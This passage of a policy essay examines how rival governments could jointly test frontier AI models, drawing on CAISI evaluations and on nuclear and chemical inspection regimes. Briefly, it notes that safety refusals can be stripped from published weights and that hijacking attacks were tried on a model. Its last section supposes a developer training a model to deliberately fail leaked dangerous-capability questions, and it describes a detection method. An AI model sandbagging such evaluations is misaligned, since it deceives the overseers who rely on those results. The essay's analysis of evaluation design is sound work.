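| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, DeepSeek | September 2025 | Behind the American models on performance, cost and security |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| V4 Pro, DeepSeek | April 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 |
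| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI, jointly with AISI | July 2026 | Well behind the best American models at hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

CAISI (2026) explained how it calculates a lag in months. It borrows a method from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. Model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

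DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI found that the American model GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, was similar in ability to DeepSeek's model.

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched models that were only about two months old. The disagreement stems from which tests are counted. On six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5. On the other three, it trailed by 33 to 39 points. Those three are PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps secret; a partly secret test of abstract reasoning; and a set of hacking puzzles, for which CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks.

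CAISI has a good explanation for the pattern. Models may have seen the answers to public tests, and every strong model now scores above 90% on several of the mathematics tests, so those tests barely distinguish the leaders. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. But DeepSeek can't check the private tests, and it had no say in which benchmarks were chosen. The eight-month estimate could well be right, but a Chinese official would still have little reason to accept it from a US government office.

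The comparison of safeguards has a different weakness. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' extra filters on, but ran the Chinese model on CAISI's servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its own service. CAISI acknowledges that tests through Z.ai's service might have given different results. The choice is defensible because anybody can download the weights, run them without filters and remove the model's own refusals. But the test measures how dangerous the published weights are, so it is less useful to customers of Z.ai's website.

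The most obvious objection to joint testing is political. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on Chinese companies. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and Lutnick announced the first results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" in which "American AI dominates". CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. That may be fair to measure, but CAISI did not announce a matching count of American government narratives.

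The later results make simple bias less likely. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. But in 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. An office that only wanted to make Chinese models look bad could have left out the last two findings.

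### Which half anyone can check

The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 together, without the government of China, where its developer, Moonshot, is based. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average K3 reached step 17, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into.

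The institutes published this on 23 July, and Moonshot was due to release K3's weights by 27 July, so the institutes probably ran the model on somebody else's servers. They ran only a few tests because of how it was hosted. Testing on another party's servers exposes the test questions to whoever operates them. CAISI had avoided this with GLM-5.2 by running the weights on its own machines.

A Chinese institute that wanted to test GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 would face that disadvantage and several others. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. If the institute got an account anyway, it would be testing the public version, whose filters block much of what a hacking test asks for, so it would underestimate the model's hacking ability. The developers could also read its test questions. The institute could test gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published, but it would learn little from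 that about the strongest American models.

Once Moonshot had released K3's weights, researchers in Beijing could rerun the public parts of the test to check the score. They could not check the 28.5 steps that CAISI and AISI reported for the American models, which were tested with their extra safeguards off. In nearly every comparison CAISI has published, anyone with enough chips can reproduce much of the Chinese models' results, but almost nobody outside a few institutes and companies can do so for the American models.

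Publishing weights also lets a hostile government test a developer's models and publicize the results without giving the developer a right of reply, while a developer that keeps its weights private can choose its testers. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights for this reason, CAISI would lose most of its insight into Chinese models and would have to ask the Chinese government for the kind of access that the US government took away from the UK.

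## How a testing body with rival members could be built

Rival governments have already agreed to let international bodies inspect or monitor dangerous technologies. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, and to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants. All three also signed the treaty behind the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors for nuclear explosions. Each of these bodies had to settle who could inspect, what inspectors could see and whom they could tell, as an AI testing body would.

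### The nuclear inspectors

Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons sign an agreement with the IAEA based on a 1972 model, which is reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Each country counts its own uranium and plutonium. IAEA inspectors check the count with their own measurements, and the agency states how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is.

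A country can refuse an inspector at any time, and the IAEA then has to propose someone else. If a country keeps refusing, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors decides what to do. The agency and its staff have legal immunity for their official work, so a country cannot prosecute an inspector for what she writes in a report.

The IAEA may not pass what it learns to other governments, apart from details that the Board needs to do its job. It can publish a summary of the material it monitors only if the Board and the countries concerned agree. If a country considers the design of a plant especially sensitive, the inspectors read the plans on the country's premises and leave them there.

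The IAEA's inspection system has never treated all countries equally, because the five recognised nuclear powers did not have to accept inspections. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their nuclear activities to the IAEA anyway, except those with direct significance for national security. The offers helped persuade West Germany and Japan to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

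Politics disrupted the IAEA's work most seriously in Iran. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board censured Iran over old traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and a day later Israel began air strikes, which the United States later joined. According to the Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*, the IAEA's failure to condemn the strikes was the final straw for Iran. The IAEA (2025) reported that it withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and that Iran passed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. By then the agency had lost access to every safeguarded facility in Iran except the Bushehr power plant.

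That November the Board passed a motion from the United States, France, Germany and Britain demanding that Iran comply. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 19 members voted in favour, China, Russia and Niger voted against, and 12 abstained. By September 2026 Iran had completely stopped cooperating, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026). An earlier EU statement had still counted one of 22 facilities as open.

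The IAEA lost its access after a member of its own Board bombed sites the agency was supposed to inspect, and its inspectors' immunities could not prevent this. An AI testing body would face similar suspicion if a member government sanctioned or hacked a company soon after the body had tested the company's model.

The IAEA remains open to almost any state, and most countries still follow the same model agreement. Its members have never had an equal say. The agency can still decide what to report, but it cannot inspect a country that shuts it out.

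### The chemical weapons inspectors

The OPCW carries out the inspections that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. Many of the plants it visits are ordinary factories with commercial secrets, so it has very detailed confidentiality rules.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, the OPCW sends every member a list of proposed inspectors with their nationalities and qualifications. A member has 30 days to refuse any of them without giving a reason. It can also object later, but it cannot remove anyone from a team once the OPCW has announced the inspection. These rules let a government keep out people it distrusts while preventing it from obstructing an inspection by rejecting inspectors at the last minute.

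OPCW inspectors have much the same protection as diplomats. The inspected country cannot arrest them, search their papers or seize their samples, and it must give them multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years. Only the OPCW's director-general can waive their immunity.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. No member appears to have done so yet, but the rules for these inspections are the most useful model for AI because they assume that the two governments distrust each other. The Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* bars citizens of both countries from the inspection team. The accusing country may send an observer at its own expense. The observer can make recommendations but sees only what the inspected country allows.

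The inspected country has to let the team in, but it can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The Convention calls this managed access. Staff may cover equipment, log off computers, remove papers or admit only one inspector to a room. They can ask the inspectors to pick a few buildings at random instead of seeing them all. They can also limit chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present, so that it reveals nothing else about the factory's process. In return, the country must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hid is irrelevant to the accusation.

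Factory staff usually take the samples while the inspectors watch, and the inspected country may keep part of each one. If samples leave the site, at least two approved laboratories analyse them. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a student conference, laboratories have to take part in proficiency tests to keep their approval. In these tests, a laboratory analyses samples whose contents the organisers already know. The inspection report is confidential. The inspected country can attach comments, and inspectors who disagree with their colleagues can attach their own observations.

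Congress weakened these rules when it wrote the Convention into American law in 1998. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, no sample from an inspection in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad, and the president may refuse an inspection if he decides it may threaten national security. If a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant before it can go ahead. The Congressional Research Service (2002) explained that Congress wanted to protect national security and companies' secrets, while the Convention's supporters feared other countries would copy the limits and make the treaty less effective.

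The ban on exporting samples undermines the two-laboratory rule. Both laboratories that analyse an American sample have to be in the United States, so a Chinese official who doubts the result cannot ask a laboratory he trusts for a second opinion.

The OPCW has kept open access and shared rules. But the United States has weakened equal say by giving itself exceptions that other members do not have, and independent decision-making by letting its president overrule the OPCW's choice of what to inspect.

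### The test-ban monitors

The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty has never entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, but eight of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, has meanwhile worked as a preparatory commission in Vienna, where Austria grants it immunities similar to those of other international organisations in the city.

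The CTBTO cannot carry out inspections until its treaty takes effect. If it does, members will be able to refuse individual inspectors in advance and use managed access, much as they do at the OPCW. For now the CTBTO relies on more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories worldwide, which detect shock waves and radioactive particles. Unlike the IAEA, it shares its data with every member, which causes little trouble because recordings of ground tremors reveal few secrets.

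The nuclear test-ban monitoring network's independence is weaker than its technology because host countries can stop sending data. In August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site in northern Russia killed several people and released radiation, and within days several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data to the treaty organization in Vienna. Russian officials said that supplying data was voluntary, which was correct because the treaty was not in force. Some of the stations soon resumed sending data, and those in other countries had kept working throughout.

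Testing an AI model whose weights are public resembles this kind of monitoring. CAISI did not need Chinese consent to test DeepSeek's models, just as a station in Norway does not need Russian consent to record an explosion in Russia. The CTBTO has kept open access and its shared network, and its members formally have an equal say, but a host government can switch off the stations it hosts.

### From chemical samples to AI models

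The counterparts in this table are inferences from the OPCW's rules.

| OPCW rule | Possible counterpart in an AI test |
|---|---|
| Staff cover sensitive equipment | Testers question the model without seeing its weights or training methods |
| Analysis shows only whether a listed chemical is present | The report states only whether the model reached the danger threshold |
| Inspectors pick buildings at random | The testing body draws questions at random from a larger bank |
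| The inspected country keeps part of each sample | Developer and testers both keep a digital fingerprint of the exact model |
| Two approved laboratories analyse each sample | Institutes from two blocs run the test separately |
| Laboratories take proficiency tests | Institutes first test a public model and have to reach matching scores |

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) similarly suggests that automated monitoring might allow closer inspection of model training without exposing secrets.

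The comparison with chemical inspections is imperfect. Under the chemical rules, an inspected country has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them onto the site. A chemical factory would struggle to remove every trace in that time, but a developer could swap a dangerous model for a harmless one in minutes. The table therefore includes a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. It proves which model the testers used, but somebody still has to check later that the developer is selling the same one.

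Secrecy also distorts AI tests, unlike chemical tests. Covering a machine does not change whether a sample contains nerve gas, but hiding how a model works can lower its score, because testers need the developer's advice to get the best performance from it. Even a thorough AI test proves less than a clean chemical sample. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

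### One test, four designs

Suppose an American lab and China's Z.ai, which still appears to be on the Entity List, each have an unreleased model. Both models will take the same test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The test has 200 secret questions about the steps where such attempts usually fail.

The listing does not stop Z.ai from giving its model to a tester, and testers would hide the questions from any developer anyway. But if the questions contain controlled biological information, the testers could not run them on Z.ai's own servers or send Z.ai a detailed account of what its model got right, even though Z.ai would need that account to fix the problem.

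**An open association.** This would be a Swiss non-profit like RISC-V International, with companies, universities and institutes as members. Applying that form to secret testing is an inference. The nearest published idea is the International AI Organisation proposed by Trager and others and described by Scholefield and colleagues, which could be non-governmental but would certify countries, not companies. Engineers from both labs could join the association on equal terms and help write the public method. But governments would be unlikely to share weapons questions with a private body that lacks immunities, because a court could demand its files. Scholefield and colleagues report a similar split in proposals for national audits, where private firms would run routine benchmarks and security-cleared public staff would handle critical risks.

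**A network of institutes.** This option would add a Chinese institute to the existing network, which is again an inference, since no member appears to have proposed it. Developers would not take part directly, but that might not reassure them. CAISI, which would hold a copy of Z.ai's results, is part of the department that put Z.ai on the Entity List, and the American lab would worry about what the Chinese institute told Z.ai. Ho and colleagues warn that a club of aligned countries decides more easily but may find it harder to recruit others later. The network is in roughly that position with China now.

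**A treaty organisation.** Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty, with the United States and China as parties, under which a network of institutes would audit every model above a computing threshold. If the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure that its developer paused. Ho and colleagues describe an organisation that would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. Judging by the OPCW, such a body would run the test on Z.ai by having testers from third countries run both models on the organisation's machines, or in a sealed room at each developer, and both governments could send an observer. Finding testers would be a problem, because much of the expertise is in the United States, Britain and China, and China might refuse British testers.

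A treaty is also slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Countries would need a reason to join. Ho and colleagues suggest that members could refuse AI imports from countries the organisation has not certified, as countries can refuse flights from places that do not meet international aviation standards. That would put much less pressure on the United States or China than on a small country.

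**National testing with mutually recognised methods.** Scholefield and colleagues cite Ziosi and others, who argue that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country, so they would have to accept each other's results. CAISI would test the American lab and a Chinese institute would test Z.ai. Both would follow the same public method but use their own secret questions. Export controls would hardly matter because no question would cross a border.

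| Design | Who may attend | Who sees the questions | Who holds the results | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open association | Both labs at meetings on method, only the association's staff at the test | The association's staff, who would probably have to write their own | The association, under Swiss law | Members, including both labs |
| Network with China | Staff of the institutes | Each institute sees its own and any that others share | Every institute that takes part | Each government, for its own staff |
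| Treaty organisation | Testers from third countries and an observer from each government | A few vetted international staff | The organisation, with confidential reports to both governments | Governments, through their dues |
| National testing | The lab's own national institute | Each institute sees only its own | Each institute, which sends the other a summary | Each government, for its own tests |

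The association would do best on open access and equal say, but it would probably have nothing sensitive to test with. The network could keep a common method, but its decisions would not be very independent because its institutes answer to governments. A treaty organisation could give its members an equal say and be the most independent, but open access would not extend to the room where the test questions are kept. National testing would keep one shared method but leave every important decision to the two governments.

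National testing is the only design that both countries could start soon without changing any law. The institutes could begin with a proficiency test on OpenAI's gpt-oss and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, and recognise each other only if their scores agreed. This would prove that the institutes are competent, but an institute that measures a public model accurately can still lie about a secret one made by its own national champion. The IAEA deals with this problem by letting each country account for its own nuclear material and then taking independent measurements. A small treaty organisation could do the same for AI by repeating a few national tests each year, and it would be easier to negotiate than one that ran every test.

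### Seat and immunities

The host country affects whether members can get visas and how safe the body's files are, so a country outside the rivalry is the obvious choice. But basing the body in Switzerland would do little to free it from American rules, which still apply to American people and technology abroad.

Legal immunities protect a body more than its choice of host country does, and a body can sometimes get them without a treaty of its own. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is a Swiss foundation, but Switzerland gave it immunities by agreement, and President George W. Bush granted it immunities in the United States by executive order in 2006. An AI association could ask for the same, though a US president could revoke any immunities granted by executive order.

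Immunities may still fail when a body needs them most. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, a treaty body the United States has not joined, and it later sanctioned several of the court's judges. A testing body would be somewhat safer if the United States were a member, because Washington would lose access to the results if it sanctioned the testers. But this would protect the body only while Washington valued those results.

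### Funding and votes

If developers pay for tests, the testing body depends on the companies it judges, and the richest companies may gain influence, as they can by buying board seats at RISC-V International. Government dues avoid this but let large payers apply pressure by withholding money. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 2011 after the agency admitted Palestine. An AI body could cap any country's share of the budget and keep a year's costs in reserve. Both ideas are inferences, and the cap would shrink the budget. Under the IAEA's model agreement, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, each side pays its own costs, but the agency pays for any extra measurements its inspectors request. An AI body that paid for its own computing time could run longer tests without asking the developer's permission.

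Voting rules can decide whether a difficult test happens. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members and can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of them, or 31, vote against it, so 11 countries could let an inspection go ahead. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, an inspection would need 30 votes in favour from a council of 51, so 22 countries could block it by not supporting it. An AI body that wanted to test powerful members' companies would do better with the OPCW's rule.

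The drawback is that a few governments could harass a rival's developers with repeated requests. If a country abuses its right to request inspections, the OPCW's council can ask it to pay some of the cost. An AI body could limit each member to a fixed number of requests a year.

A great power may also refuse to join a council if other members can vote it out, as they did to Russia at the OPCW in 2023. The IAEA reserves some Board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI body would probably need a similar rule for the United States and China, though members would then have a less equal say.

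### A standing licence

A standing licence is permission that a government gives in advance to everyone who meets its conditions. The EAR already contain one for inspectors, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. It lets exporters send the IAEA equipment and software for its inspections without applying for a licence each time. For the OPCW, it also covers knowledge, so foreign inspectors may look at controlled American equipment, hear engineers explain it, and use what they learned in their work abroad. They may not take American samples out of the country.

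An AI testing body with Chinese members would not qualify under the existing regulation. The route for friendly governments excludes any civil organisation, such as the United Nations or the World Bank, that has even one member government outside an approved list. Another route covers joint programmes between the US government and international organisations, but it excludes items that BIS controls because of chemical or biological weapons. That would rule out the most sensitive questions in a biological weapons test.

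BIS would therefore have to write a new provision, probably modelled on the one for the OPCW. This and the conditions that follow are inferences. The provision would have to cover model access and test questions as well as equipment, and protect the body's testers from orders like the June letter to Anthropic. China would presumably need to issue a matching licence so that Z.ai could hand over an unreleased model and Chinese scientists could contribute questions.

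A government can withdraw a standing licence, as BIS withdrew its 5G clause after three months. The OPCW's licence is safer because the United States has ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and withdrawing the licence would make its treaty obligations harder to meet. An AI body without a treaty would lack this protection. National security officials might also object that a foreign tester would take home what she learned. The United States accepts that risk with OPCW inspectors, but a chemical inspector learns about one factory, while an AI tester might learn a technique that works on every model. An AI licence could reasonably exclude elicitation methods at first, although the tests would then be less reliable.

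### Public methods and secret questions

All four designs depend on publishing the method and keeping the questions secret, so a rival has little reason to believe the result, as with CAISI's tests of DeepSeek. One possible solution, again an inference, is for each side to write half the questions and for a neutral office to hold them all, so that neither government sees the other's half.

Comparing a model's scores on the two halves would also help show whether one side had leaked its questions. A high score on this test counts against the developer, so a company that obtained the questions would train its model to get them wrong. Suppose Z.ai's model answers 70 of the 100 American questions correctly but only 40 of the 100 Chinese ones. To check whether the Chinese questions are harder, the testers also run a model from a third country, which answers 50 from each half correctly. If a model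 were equally good at both halves, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 14 points only about one time in twenty. The 30-point gap suggests that somebody showed Z.ai the Chinese questions, although its model might instead be weaker on the subjects that Chinese scientists chose.

The simplest rule would be to judge each model only on questions the other side wrote, but each government could then make its rival's model look dangerous by writing easy questions. To prevent this, the neutral office would have to try every question on the third-country model first and reject any that were too easy, so both governments would need to trust its staff with the full list.
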